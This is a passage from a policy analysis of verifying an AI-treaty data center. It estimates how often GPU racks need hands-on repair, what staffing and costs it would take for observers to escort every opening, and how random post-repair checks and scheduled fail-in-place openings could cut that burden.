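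For this repair, the usual roles are reversed: the verifier's technician does the work and the operator's expert watches, because the operator fears that the new card will leak the operator's secrets. Random selection can help both sides. They could keep ten identical cards under both seals, draw one at random for the unit, and each take a few of the others to examine. The verifier would look for ways to falsify records, and the operator would look for ways to leak data.

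The four checks are fairly easy for a single card. The observers confirm its identity, connect its one cable to the agreed port, compare it with photographs of the examined cards, and read its firmware. But a card that passes these checks could still work badly with the rest of the unit. The IAEA requires its staff to validate how components work together even after validating each one separately. The verifier should therefore send known traffic past the repaired unit and confirm that the summary it receives is correct.

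The verifier still needs to know what happened while the card was broken. IAEA systems that transmit data remotely also record it internally as a backup, and regular reports on the equipment's condition help to show when a fault began. If the monitoring unit kept recording after its card failed, the verifier can collect the signed records and check that none are missing. If the records are complete, the failure caused a delay but no loss of knowledge.

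If the unit stopped recording for six hours, no later inspection can recover the missing traffic. Re-verification can check only the objects that remain in the rack, so the verifier could confirm on Wednesday that every chip and cable was in its proper place and still not know whether the two groups had spent the night training a forbidden model together.

The IAEA guards against such gaps by using two surveillance or containment measures that don't share a failure mode or a method of tampering. The data center could likewise put a second monitor on the same link, with a different design and its own power supply. If the link has only one monitor, the safest rule would be to shut the link down whenever that monitor stops working. This would be costly for an honest operator, but it would remove a dishonest operator's reason for breaking the card.

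The verifier should keep the failed card, since it may show whether the failure was natural. The operator could object that the card still holds fragments of its traffic. Specialists from both sides could examine it together on site, and destroy it there once they agreed on why it failed.

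## How often AI data centers need hands-on repair

Checks that add 20 to 50 minutes to a repair are manageable if technicians open one rack a week but much harder to fit in if they open a hundred a day. AI data center operators rarely publish how often technicians open machines. They are more likely to publish how often large training jobs stop, because a stopped job leaves thousands of expensive GPUs idle.

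Job interruptions, hardware faults and machine openings are separate events. A software bug can interrupt a job on working hardware. A GPU fault may disappear after a remote reset, while another fault may require a technician to open the same machine three times. Seals and observers are needed only for openings, so anyone planning for them has to convert the published figures into numbers of openings.

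### Interruptions of training jobs

Large training jobs stop often because thousands of GPUs work in step, and one failure usually halts them all until the job restarts from a saved copy. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures from Meta: a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them hardware-related. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes.

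At eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs fill 12,500 servers, so the first rate implies about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. The second rate, one failure every 18 minutes, comes to 80 a day. A larger cluster needs more network equipment to connect its GPUs, which might explain part of the gap, but it is safer to treat 29 and 80 as the ends of a range.

Most other clusters fall within or very close to that range. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports 6.50 and 2.34 failures per 1,000 servers per day at two older Meta clusters over 11 months. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers with Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. It also cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs.

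New types of hardware can be much less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, reports an average of 5.52 disruptions a day on a cluster of just over 1,600 AI chips during its initial deployment.

| Cluster | Interruptions or failures per 1,000 servers per day | Equivalent per day at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 29 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 6.4 | 80 |
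| Meta, Llama 3 training | 3.8 | 47 |
| Meta, less reliable research cluster | 6.5 | 81 |
| Meta, more reliable research cluster | 2.3 | 29 |
| B200 cluster, 504 GPUs | 4.9 | 61 |
| Microsoft, newly installed chips | Up to 28 | Up to 345 |

The conversions assume eight chips per server and a failure rate that grows in proportion to the number of chips. If Microsoft's experience is typical, a verifier would have the most work in a site's first months, when its observers have the least practice.

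The rate can also change a lot at an established site. On Meta's less reliable research cluster, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. One period of frequent failures came from a bug in the GPUs' driver software, which Meta fixed without replacing anything. Another came from faulty network links on a handful of servers. A new automatic health check could also make the rate appear to rise by finding faults that had previously gone unnoticed.

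### How many interruptions lead to an opening

Many faults go away when the operator restarts the job. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) calls failures "hardware-operable" when training can resume on the same machines without any reset, repair or replacement. It cites a study of a 256-GPU cluster in which restarting the training processes could resolve 73% of failures.

The share was much lower at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs. Retrying resolved 22.70% of failures, returning to an earlier version of the code resolved another 9.20%, and removing machines that automatic checks had flagged as faulty resolved 32.52%.

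Even a machine that the operator removes from a job may not need to be opened. When ByteDance's software can't tell which machine is at fault, it removes a group of suspect machines so the job can continue. In one case it removed six machines, and several days of testing showed that only two had defective GPUs.

Resets and reboots clear other faults. Ten of the 17 failures that Lablup recorded produced an Nvidia error code, and the recommended response to all ten was to restart the software, reset the GPU or reboot the server. A technician would presumably be needed only if the error kept returning.

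Meta's 78% may also overstate the need for repairs. In Salpekar and colleagues' list of causes, the categories named for a physical part account for only about 60% of interruptions. The largest are GPU memory, at 22.9%, and devices attached to the server's internal connections, at 18.0%. Some of the storage drives failed because of a firmware bug. Another 37 interruptions involved numerical errors, including silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. Meta traced all 37 to only seven machines.

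Interruption counts also miss some repairs. Servers often have more fans and power supplies than they need, so one can fail without stopping a job, but someone still has to replace it. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes a failure of one port on a two-port network card, which slowed the job but did not stop it. In another case, a power fault made one server run about three times slower, and the other 95 servers in the job had to wait for it. Counts based on a single job also leave out machines that were idle or doing other work.

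IBM's record of crashed servers is probably closer to a count of how often servers were opened. Over two years, an average of about 2% of its servers crashed each month, and 5% did in the worst case. The most common cause was a failure of the board that holds the GPUs, which the vendor usually had to fix or replace, while IBM staff could replace failed memory modules. At 12,500 servers, those rates would mean 8 to 21 crashed servers a day. The record leaves out hardware faults that did not cause a crash. It also leaves out IBM's most frequent problem, a slowdown in the connections inside a server, but a reset fixed that at least 95% of the time.

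*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* offers some evidence that repairs rise in line with failures. Of the two Meta clusters it covers, the less reliable one had 2.8 times the failure rate of the other, and staff replaced its GPUs at about three times the rate. Estimating openings as a share of interruptions therefore seems reasonable, although the right share is uncertain.

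### Google's repair loop

A technician may have to open a machine several times for one repair because the first visit may not fix the fault. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that each machine at Google has more than 100 field-replaceable units, several of which can produce the same symptoms.

When monitoring software detects a problem, it takes the machine offline for many hours of stress tests. A machine that passes goes back to work without a repair. If it fails, an AI system called HardwareDx estimates which parts are faulty, and Google's software gives a technician repair instructions. The machine then repeats the tests, and the cycle continues until it passes. After a certain number of rounds, expert technicians take over the diagnosis.

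The technician often starts by reseating a part, which means removing it and plugging it back in. If a processor seems faulty, for example, Google's plan is to reseat it, then replace it, and finally replace the motherboard. A persistent fault could therefore take three visits. Reseating is a minor job for the operator because it uses no new parts, but it still counts as a full opening for the verifier, since the technician has handled the processor and could have put back a different one.

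These visits would normally be separate openings. The tests take many hours and the wait for a technician is longer, so the verifier would want the rack sealed in between. Wen and colleagues do not give an average number of rounds. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a simulator of failures in AI clusters, assumes that a manual repair fails 20% of the time. If each attempt had the same chance of success, this would mean an average of 1.25 visits per repair. *AIReSim*'s values are illustrative, so Google's true figure could be quite different.

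Wrong diagnoses add to the number of visits. Google found one pattern in which a bad memory module also slowed the connections inside the machine. The company's older system of hand-written rules treated the bad memory and the slow connections as two faults, so technicians could replace healthy parts or make an extra visit. Replacing a working part can therefore be an ordinary mistake, though an observer might find it suspicious.

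Better diagnosis should help reduce repair visits. In a live trial, HardwareDx cut the average repair time for machines with Nvidia's H100 GPUs by 18.3% compared with rule-based diagnosis. The trial covered only 225 repairs, and the result does not show how much of the saving came from fewer visits.

### How long a machine stays out of service

A job can resume long before anyone repairs the broken machine. At Microsoft, the average time to resume an interrupted job fell from about two and a half hours in March 2025 to under ten minutes in July, because software began moving the work to healthy machines. By July, the software resumed jobs after almost 98% of hardware failures without human help. That figure covers only job recovery, so some of the faulty machines may still have needed a technician.

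*SIGMA* reports that repairs often take several days. The time needed to detect a fault and test the machine fell from about 56 hours in March to 5 hours in August, but these figures exclude the wait for the repair itself. Pattabiraman and colleagues give example times of 30 minutes for an automated repair and three days for a manual one.

An operator with enough spare machines could therefore wait an hour or two for an observer without much effect on its training. IBM kept about 10% of its servers in reserve so it could always restart a job at full size. An operator with few spares would have a stronger reason to object to any delay.

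### Machines that fail repeatedly

In the cluster that Lablup studied, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Some of these exclusions were precautions, and at least two of the three servers were often excluded for being slow, so the share of exclusions is not a direct measure of repairs.

Meta calls such machines "lemon nodes". Its engineers identified 40 of them across the two research clusters, including 24 in the less reliable cluster, or 1.2% of its machines. GPUs were the cause in 28.2% of cases, memory modules in 20.5% and optical parts in 2.6%. After Meta began removing these machines, the share of large jobs that failed fell from 14% to 4%.

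Machines that fail repeatedly make the repair log harder for a verifier to interpret. If technicians open one rack six times in a month, the pattern of visits looks the same whether they are trying to fix a defective machine or using the repairs as cover for gradual changes.

Repairs can also cause new faults. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) discusses Microsoft's Project Natick, in which sealed underwater servers failed at about one eighth the rate of similar servers on land. Microsoft attributed this partly to the nitrogen inside the capsule and partly to the absence of people who might bump equipment, pull cables or make maintenance mistakes. The two effects are hard to separate, but some repairs probably lead to others.

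### Liquid-cooled racks and network links

Most of these figures come from servers with eight GPUs, but newer systems put many more in one unit. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that holds 72 GPUs. It has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, and nine switch trays that connect the GPUs. A site with 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,390 of these racks. If each rack had only a single seal on its door, a technician replacing one compute tray would also have access to the 68 GPUs in the other trays.

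Liquid cooling systems can leak. *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025) assumes three to five leaks per 100 racks a year and an average repair time of six hours. At that rate, 1,390 racks would have 42 to 70 leaks a year, or about one a week. These numbers are simulation inputs, not measurements, but even several times as many leaks would add little to the daily total. The paper also assumes that the operator shuts down two or three neighbouring racks as a precaution, so a leak could still be disruptive for a verifier.

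Network links are a larger source of uncertainty. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month. With one such link per GPU, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about two failures a day. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that each link lasts five years on average, which would mean about 55 failures a day at the same site.

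Alibaba's figure deserves more weight because it comes from working equipment, whereas the five-year lifetime is hypothetical. Meta's data also point to a low number. Switches and cables caused 5.3% of the interruptions on its 32,000 GPUs. Applying that share to the range for 100,000 GPUs gives between one and a half and four interruptions a day. But a link can fail without stopping a job, and many links recover on their own after a brief outage, so neither the interruption count nor the failure count matches the number of cables and optical parts that technicians replace.

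### An estimate for 100,000 GPUs

The estimate below is for a site with 12,500 servers that is past its difficult first months. It counts each visit to a machine or network link as one opening. It leaves out planned upgrades, work on the building, coolant leaks and repairs to the verifier's own equipment.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Job interruptions per day | 29 | 80 |
| Share that lead to a hands-on repair | One third | 78% |
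| Machines needing repair per day | 10 | 62 |
| Visits per repair | 1.25 | 2 |
| Openings for these repairs | 12 | 125 |
| Openings for network links | 2 | 27 |
| Openings for fans, power supplies and similar parts | 2 | 11 |
| Total openings per day | About 16 | About 160 |

The low share of one third is close to the 32.52% of failures that ByteDance resolved by removing flagged machines. The high share is based on the assumption that every hardware-related interruption at Meta needed a technician. The low number of visits comes from the 20% failure rate in the AIReSim simulator. The high number is based on the assumption that the technician always reseats a part and later has to return to replace it.

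For network links, the low figure uses Alibaba's failure rate. The high figure assumes a five-year lifetime and that half of the failures clear up without a visit. The numbers for fans and power supplies are guesses that one server in 20 needs such a repair each year in the low case and one in three in the high case. Some link failures also interrupt jobs, so the totals count a few repairs twice.

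Technicians at this one site would open machines between about 5,700 and almost 60,000 times a year. Even the low estimate would match the IAEA's 2021 total for passive seals.

A few dozen openings a day seems more likely than 160. The high estimate combines several pessimistic assumptions, and even IBM's worst monthly crash rate would produce only about 21 broken machines a day. The estimate depends most on the share of interruptions that lead to a repair and the number of visits each repair takes. It would fall to about 90 if only a third of the 80 interruptions led to a repair, or to about 100 if every repair took a single visit. An operator could work out both figures from its existing repair tickets, so a verifier should ask for both figures before deciding how many observers a site needs.

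## Whether every opening can be escorted and checked

Two observers and a careful log can cover one tray swap. Doing the same for every opening at a site with 100,000 GPUs is much harder, and a pessimist could argue that it can't be done:

1. Each opening breaks continuity of knowledge for everything the technician could reach.
2. The verifier can restore it only by having competent observers watch the work, or by re-verifying the equipment afterwards.
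3. A large AI data center has tens of openings a day.
4. Each opening takes hours of qualified people's time to watch and check.
5. Covering every opening would therefore need more people, or cause more delay, than the verifier or the operator will accept.

Most of this argument holds up, although the size of each break depends on how much equipment is behind the seal. If anything, the argument overstates how well observation and re-verification work, since some violations would escape both. The estimate of 16 to 160 openings a day is uncertain, but even 16 a day means one every hour and a half.

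The conclusion is more doubtful because it depends on what the two sides are willing to accept. A cost that an inspectorate could not afford might be minor for a company with billions of dollars of hardware at the facility.

### The work in 60 openings a day

Suppose the site has 60 openings a day, which is probably high, though far below 160. Suppose each opening occupies two observers for two hours. In the imaginary tray swap, rack 12 was open for only 48 minutes, but the observers also had to collect seals, walk to the rack, confirm numbers with the off-site office and return the used seals. A full set of identity, cable and firmware checks would take longer. Two hours seems a reasonable average, though nobody has measured it.

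Sixty openings a day would require 60 × 2 × 2 × 365 = 87,600 person-hours a year, or 10,950 eight-hour days. Ten openings a day would require 1,825 eight-hour days a year, 16 would require 2,920, and 160 would require 29,200.

IAEA inspectors spent 14,777 days in the field in 2024, checking nuclear material. They spent 14,302 days there in 2023 and, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification*, 14,066 in 2022. One data center with 60 openings a day would need about three quarters as many days as the agency spends in the field worldwide.

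The two figures measure slightly different things. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) explains that the agency counts calendar days, including the travel and rest periods that go with each visit. The 10,950 days include only work at the site, so counting both the same way would make the data center look even more demanding.

The IAEA spread its 14,777 days over 1,388 facilities and other locations, an average of fewer than 11 days each. So few are enough because much nuclear material stays in place for months behind seals and cameras. Some plants take up far more days than the average, though. At Rokkasho in Japan, the IAEA jointly runs an on-site laboratory to analyse samples of nuclear material. For a data center with resident observers, Rokkasho is a closer precedent than a spent-fuel store that inspectors visit occasionally.

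Sixty openings a day would also use 21,900 seals a year at one seal per opening, or 65,700 at three, as in the imaginary tray swap. For comparison, the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals worldwide in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). With reusable electronic seals, the verifier would buy and destroy fewer seals, but someone would still have to check them.

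### Waiting for an observer

A site would need more observers than the average day requires, because machines don't fail on a schedule. At 60 openings a day, an average of 2.5 arise each hour and each occupies a team of two for two hours, so five teams are busy on average. With only five teams, the site could never make up the time lost when a team stood idle during a quiet hour, and the queue would keep growing.

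A simple queueing model roughly estimates how much slack the site needs. It assumes that openings arise at random at a steady average rate, that their lengths vary randomly around two hours, and that teams take them in order. The Erlang C formula gives the share of openings that have to wait. The mean wait is that share multiplied by the average length of an opening and divided by the number of teams beyond the first five.

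With six teams, 59% of openings wait, and the mean wait across all openings is 0.59 × 2 ÷ 1 hours, or about 1.2 hours. With eight teams, 17% wait, and that mean falls to 0.17 × 2 ÷ 3 hours, or about 7 minutes.

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,750 of them after leave, illness and training. Keeping eight teams of two on duty around the clock therefore takes about 80 employees.

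| Teams on duty | Openings that have to wait | Mean wait | Staff for round-the-clock cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nearly all, eventually | Keeps growing | 50 |
| 6 | 59% | 1.2 hours | 60 |
| 7 | 32% | 19 minutes | 70 |
| 8 | 17% | 7 minutes | 80 |

With six teams, about 8% of openings, or roughly five a day, would wait more than four hours, well above the mean. With eight teams, almost none would wait that long, but the teams would spend three eighths of their time on duty with nothing to watch.

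Smaller sites get less work out of each observer. A site with 16 openings a day would have enough work for only about 13 people, but it would need three teams, or 30 staff, to keep waits similarly rare. A site with 160 openings a day would need 18 teams, or 180 staff.

The model assumes a steady average failure rate, so it underestimates the backlog in bad months. At Meta's less reliable research cluster, the failure rate varied sevenfold over time. Suppose a faulty batch of parts doubles openings to 120 a day for 30 days. Eight teams can handle at most 96 a day, so the backlog grows by 24 a day and reaches 720 machines, almost 6% of the site's servers. After the failure rate returns to normal, the teams need another 20 days to catch up.

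A dishonest operator might fake such a surge, since faults are easy to report and hard to disprove, and then ask for permission to make some repairs unobserved. The best protection would be a firm rule that no one opens a rack without an observer. A false surge would then mostly hurt the operator, whose machines would stand idle. But a real surge would hurt an honest operator in the same way, so an honest operator would probably want a better arrangement before signing the agreement.

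### What observers and delays would cost

One reply to the pessimist is that 80 observers would cost little compared with 100,000 GPUs. In 2023, the IAEA had 848 safeguards staff, a regular budget of €162 million and €28 million in extra contributions. That is about €224,000 per person, including equipment, laboratories and travel. At that rate, 80 observers would cost about €18 million a year, or roughly $20 million.

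If each eight-GPU tray costs $300,000, as in the earlier example of random sampling, 12,500 trays cost $3.75 billion, or $750 million a year over five years, excluding the building, the network and the electricity. The observers would add less than 3% to that annual cost. The tray price is only an assumption, but even at half that price the observers would add little more than 5%.

Dividing the IAEA's whole safeguards budget by its days in the field gives a less favourable estimate of about €13,300 per day. At that rate, 10,950 days would cost about €145 million, or around a fifth of the yearly cost of the trays. This is probably too high for a single building, because it includes the cost of satellite images, analysis of whole countries' nuclear programs and travel between more than a thousand places. But $20 million is probably too low, because the verifier would need some analysts and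 laboratories of its own to examine firmware and spare parts.

Smaller sealed units would reduce the number of staff needed. With a seal on each compute tray, the observers would have to account for only four GPUs after a swap, instead of all 72 in a rack. If this cut the average opening from two hours to one, then with five teams only 13% of openings would have to wait for a team, and the mean wait would be 3 minutes. The site would need 50 staff instead of 80.

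Sealing each tray separately also limits the effect of an observer's mistake, because a missing log entry puts one tray in doubt instead of a whole rack. It does not reduce the number of failures, however. A site with 1,390 racks of 18 compute trays would need about 25,000 tray seals, roughly as many as the IAEA verifies in a year. A technician might also have to open the rack's shared network or cooling equipment, which tray seals do not cover.

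The cost of waiting depends mostly on whether the operator has spare machines. A $300,000 tray that lasts five years costs about $7 per hour. If a spare takes over its work, a 1.2-hour delay costs less than $10 in hardware. If there is no spare and the whole training job has to stop, 12,500 trays sit idle, which costs about $86,000 per hour.

With six teams, an average of about three servers would be waiting for an observer. The operator could make up for the lost computing power by buying three spare servers for $900,000. Two more teams would nearly eliminate the queue, but their 20 staff would cost about €4.5 million a year. An operator with room for spares should therefore prefer the longer queue for ordinary servers, especially as manual repairs often take days. The extra teams would be worth more as protection against a bad month.

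Spare servers help less when the broken part is a switch or cooling pump that many machines share. The verifier could send a team to those repairs first. This would shift the waiting to machines the operator can more easily do without, though it would not shorten the average wait. Some repairs can't wait even for the next free team. If coolant is leaking onto live equipment, the operator has to open the rack at once, and the verifier has to check it afterwards.

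A rich and willing operator could afford eighty observers at one site, and most of the delay would cost it very little, so the pessimist's conclusion doesn't follow in that case.

A shortage of observers is much more plausible at an inspectorate that depends on governments for its budget. Ten sites needing 80 observers each would require 800, almost as many people as the IAEA's entire safeguards staff in 2023. According to Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, the head of IAEA safeguards, Massimo Aparo, considers the agency's operating environment more financially strained than ever before. When the agency revised its method for planning inspections in individual countries, it had to stay within its existing resources.

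A sensible solution would be to charge operators in proportion to their chips or openings and pay the money into a common fund. The verifier could then employ the observers itself, without depending on any one operator to fund their pay. A charge per opening would also encourage operators to buy more reliable equipment, but it might tempt them not to report some openings.

### Recruitment, fatigue and secrets

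Money alone would not quickly produce 80 competent observers. The IAEA's introductory course had 12 new inspectors in 2022 and 11 in 2024. At that pace, training 80 people would take about seven years. The agency could presumably train more with the budget and the vacancies, so these figures reflect the size of existing inspectorates more than how fast people can learn.

The shortage of suitable candidates may be harder to fix. Anyone who can recognise an altered board or a misplaced network cable could also earn well building AI clusters. Many of the most experienced people will have worked for the operator or one of its competitors, and either connection could make them unacceptable to one side. Neutral countries may have few engineers who know the latest hardware.

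The number of observers a site needs depends on whether they live nearby. The IAEA has said that its inspectors travel for around 100 days a year on average. If observers flew in and worked only 100 shifts each, the site would need about 175 of them to keep eight teams on duty. Residents could work about 220 shifts a year, so 80 would be enough. But people who live for years beside a remote data center will probably get to know its technicians well, and some may become reluctant to report them.

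Operators with a right to reject observers could also use it to weaken the monitoring. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors. The agency said this directly and seriously affected its ability to do its work in Iran, particularly at uranium enrichment plants. In June 2024 the agency's Board of Governors called on Iran to reverse the decision (IAEA, 2024).

The same tactic could be very effective at a data center. If an operator rejected 20 of the 80 observers and the verifier couldn't replace them, the mean wait would rise from 7 minutes to 1.2 hours. If it rejected 30, the remaining five teams could no longer keep up, and the backlog would keep growing. The operator could then complain about delays it caused. An agreement should therefore limit rejections, or suspend the operator's right to complain about delays until replacements arrive.

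Fatigue is a less political problem, but a serious one. Observers would spend about five hours of an average eight-hour shift watching repairs with eight teams, and nearly seven with six. They would also have to work nights and watch someone else's hands closely while doing very little themselves.

Each of the 80 observers would attend about 550 openings a year, nearly all of them innocent. If one opening in 10,000 involved a deliberate violation, an observer would encounter one about every 18 years. Observers would find it hard to stay alert for something they may never see in their careers. Planted mistakes would help, as they would with two-person teams. If the verifier planted a mistake in one of every 100 openings, each observer would face five or six a year, and the verifier would learn how often its staff missed them. However, the operator's technicians would have to cooperate, and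 they might warn the observers to speed up the repair.

More observers can also make the operator's security worse. Each would look into hundreds of open racks a year, and might learn which parts fail most often and when the operator plans to upgrade. If each independently had a 1% chance per year of leaking something important, the chance of at least one such leak in a year would be 55% with 80 observers and 26% with 30. The 1% is invented, but the calculation helps explain why an operator could afford the observers and still object to their number.

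Adding one of the operator's own escorts to each of eight teams would require about 40 more staff for round-the-clock cover, bringing the total to 120. The operator could hire these people more easily because it would not need the verifier's approval, but they too would have to know enough to tell a legitimate inspection from an attempt to learn a secret.

Rotating observers between operators would make friendships with technicians less likely, but it would also let the same person study several competing designs. A better compromise would probably be to keep each observer at one company and change their partners and shifts often. The operator could reasonably ask for a waiting period before a departing observer joined a competitor, and the verifier would have to pay observers enough to accept it.

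## Ways to reduce the number or cost of checks

A verifier without the resources to watch every repair could check a random sample, have the operator leave broken machines alone until a planned date, license outside repairers, or have robots do the work and record it. Each option has drawbacks, including making some kinds of violation harder to catch.

### Random checks after the work

Sending two observers to randomly chosen repairs would work badly, because an operator who sees them at the rack can do an honest repair and install the altered tray on a day when nobody comes. The verifier therefore has to wait until the operator has finished its repairs and recorded what it did before choosing which ones to check.

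Nuclear inspectors use mailbox declarations to reduce the number of checks they need. The operator of a fuel factory, for example, reports its receipts, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, often daily. Inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates and compare the entries with what they find. The operator doesn't know in advance which entries they will check, so any false entry could be caught.

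The drawback of random inspections is that items have to stay on site long enough for inspectors to find them. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, worked out the tradeoff for a uranium enrichment plant. With six random inspections a year, the operator would have to hold each cylinder for 32 days. The hold falls to 14 days with 14 inspections and 11 days with 18. They thought that 10 to 14 inspections a year would suit both sides. All of these schedules are designed for only a 50% chance of detecting a diversion.

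Holding is easier in a data center because a repaired machine can run while it waits for inspection. The technician would swap the tray, seal the rack, and enter the time, seal numbers and part numbers in the mailbox. The next morning, the two sides would draw a sample of racks, and observers would reopen them. Until then, the old tray would stay in the storeroom and nobody would open the rack again. The operator would both remove and apply seals, which the IAEA has avoided, so electronic seals and cameras would have to confirm the times.

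The IAEA has a simple formula for the size of the sample. Suppose that there are N swaps in a month, D of them bad, and the verifier checks n at random. Each bad swap escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. All D of them escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. If the verifier accepts a probability β of missing them all, it sets (1 − n/N)^D equal to β and solves for n:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

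This is an approximation because each draw slightly changes what is left, and it assumes that a check always recognises a bad swap.

At 60 openings a day, a site has 1,800 a month. Treating them all as swaps, and accepting a 5% chance of missing every bad one, gives these sample sizes:

| Bad swaps among 1,800 | Checks needed | Share of swaps checked |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 30 | 2% |
| 18 | 276 | 15% |
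| 5 | 812 | 45% |
| 2 | 1,398 | 78% |
| 1 | 1,710 | 95% |

For 18 bad swaps, the 276 checks come to about nine a day. If each takes two observers two hours, about eight full-time staff could do them all on day shifts, compared with 80 for full coverage. For a single bad swap, there is almost no reduction.

The verifier therefore has to decide how large a violation it needs to catch. The IAEA calculates D by dividing the amount of material that matters by the amount in each item. If each bad swap hides eight GPUs, hiding 144 takes 18 swaps, but hiding 16 takes only two. The draft treaty's threshold for monitoring is 16 H100s, and a verifier that wanted to catch violations that small within a month would have to check most of the swaps.

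An operator would gain little by spreading bad swaps out over time. If it made one a month for 18 months, and the verifier kept checking 276 swaps a month, the verifier would still have a 95% chance of catching at least one, and a nearly even chance of catching one by the fourth month.

If a check recognises tampering only half the time, the chance that 276 checks catch at least one of 18 bad swaps falls from 95% to 76%, and getting back to 95% would take about 552 checks. With one bad swap, checking all 1,800 would give a 50% chance of catching it. Scher and Thiergart think it would be easy to verify that nobody has modified a chip if the chips are tamper-evident to begin with, which current chips mostly aren't. Until they are, the verifier could copy the IAEA's practice of dividing a sample between methods and using the most precise method on the fewest items. For example, it might check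 serial numbers and cables on all 276 machines and X-ray the trays from 30 of them.

The verifier could also accept a lower chance of detection. The IAEA's usual "medium" level is 50%, which would take 68 checks if there were 18 bad swaps and 900 if there were only one. That might be enough to deter an operator with a lot to lose, but it would be less reassuring to a rival state that thinks one successful violation could be disastrous.

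Random checks after the work also succeed only if the evidence is still there. In one example from Boyer and colleagues, an enrichment plant needs 19 days of undeclared production to make enough uranium to matter, so 13 random inspections a year give about a 50% chance that at least one falls within those days. If a technician in a data center connected a forbidden cable for a single night, the same 13 inspections would have less than a 4% chance of finding it in place. Weekly inspections would raise this only to about 14%. Even if the verifier reopened every rack at each inspection, it would still need monitors on the network.

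A sample drawn from the mailbox can't include openings that the operator never logs, so those need a separate check. The enrichment proposal uses video to catch undeclared cylinders, including any that the operator tries to remove after an inspection is announced but before the inspectors arrive. At a data center, observers would have to check some seals on racks with no recorded repairs, and compare the seals' records of openings with the operator's entries in the mailbox.

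Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier trace random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction to make sure that large quantities haven't gone missing. As with spare trays, sampling suits limits on the number of chips but fails where one altered device is enough to defeat the monitoring, so the verifier should check every repair to its own monitoring equipment.

### Leaving broken machines until a planned opening

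Under fail-in-place, the operator switches off broken parts and leaves them where they are until a scheduled opening. Observers can then watch all the repairs in one visit of a few days.

*Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Microsoft built to do part of this for ordinary cloud servers. When a memory module, storage drive or fan fails, the system deactivates it and returns the server to service with slightly less capacity. In simulations of 66 clusters over six years, this reduced server repairs by 50–60% without reducing the capacity available to customers. Microsoft's *A fail-in-place approach for sustainable server operations* adds that the company was exploring doing repairs in batches, with technicians visiting a row of racks once every few weeks. It also says that liquid cooling makes each repair slower and more complicated, which is another reason to do fewer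 of them.

AI training would probably gain less from Hyrax's method. Many cloud customers rent small virtual machines that fit easily on a server with some failed parts, whereas a large training job usually needs its servers to be alike. If one of a server's eight GPUs failed, the operator would often have to take the whole server out of the job.

Judging by IBM's record, 2–5% of servers break each month. If technicians repaired them only at openings every three months, 6–15% would be out of service just before each opening and almost none just after. The average loss of capacity would be about half the peak, or 3–7.5%. With monthly openings, it would be 1–2.5%.

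Operators already hold spare capacity of roughly this size. Reflection, an AI company, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its main jobs use 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack. The other eight GPUs (11%), in two of the rack's 18 compute trays, are warm spares that run less important work until a main job needs them. One training run of about three weeks recovered from 103 interruptions, with a median time to resume training of under ten minutes. IBM's 10% reserve was similar, while the cluster Lablup studied had only three spares, or about 5%.

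Those reserves serve a different purpose, though. Wan and colleagues explain that ByteDance sizes its pool of standby machines from the daily failure rate and refills it as machines fail. A pool that has to last three months must be much larger. Suppose 2% of the trays in Reflection's racks failed each month. By the end of a quarter, about 9% of racks would have lost more than two trays and could no longer supply 64 GPUs. At 5% a month, about half would fall short. Monthly openings therefore look much more realistic than quarterly ones.

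They are also cheaper. At the earlier figure of $750 million a year for 12,500 trays, an average loss of 3–7.5% is worth about $22 million to $56 million a year. That is more than the estimated cost of 80 observers. Monthly openings would cost about $7 million to $19 million. Some of this cost isn't new, because broken machines already wait days for repair. Lyu and colleagues report that 2% of Azure's servers are waiting at any given time.

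Delaying repairs would leave far more servers out of service if failures were as frequent as 60 openings a day implies. If each opening were for a different server, more than 14% of the site's servers would break each month, and quarterly repairs would leave over a fifth of them out of service on average. The operator would need to make repairs every two weeks to keep the average share out of service below 4%.

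In return, the verifier gets long periods in which nobody has a legitimate reason to open an ordinary rack. A seal broken between scheduled openings is then a clear warning, whereas under daily repairs it would be one of dozens. Scheduling also makes better use of observers. If 2–5% of machines need repair each month, a monthly opening would cover 250 to 625 machines, and 40 observers could watch all the repairs in three to eight working days before moving on to another site.

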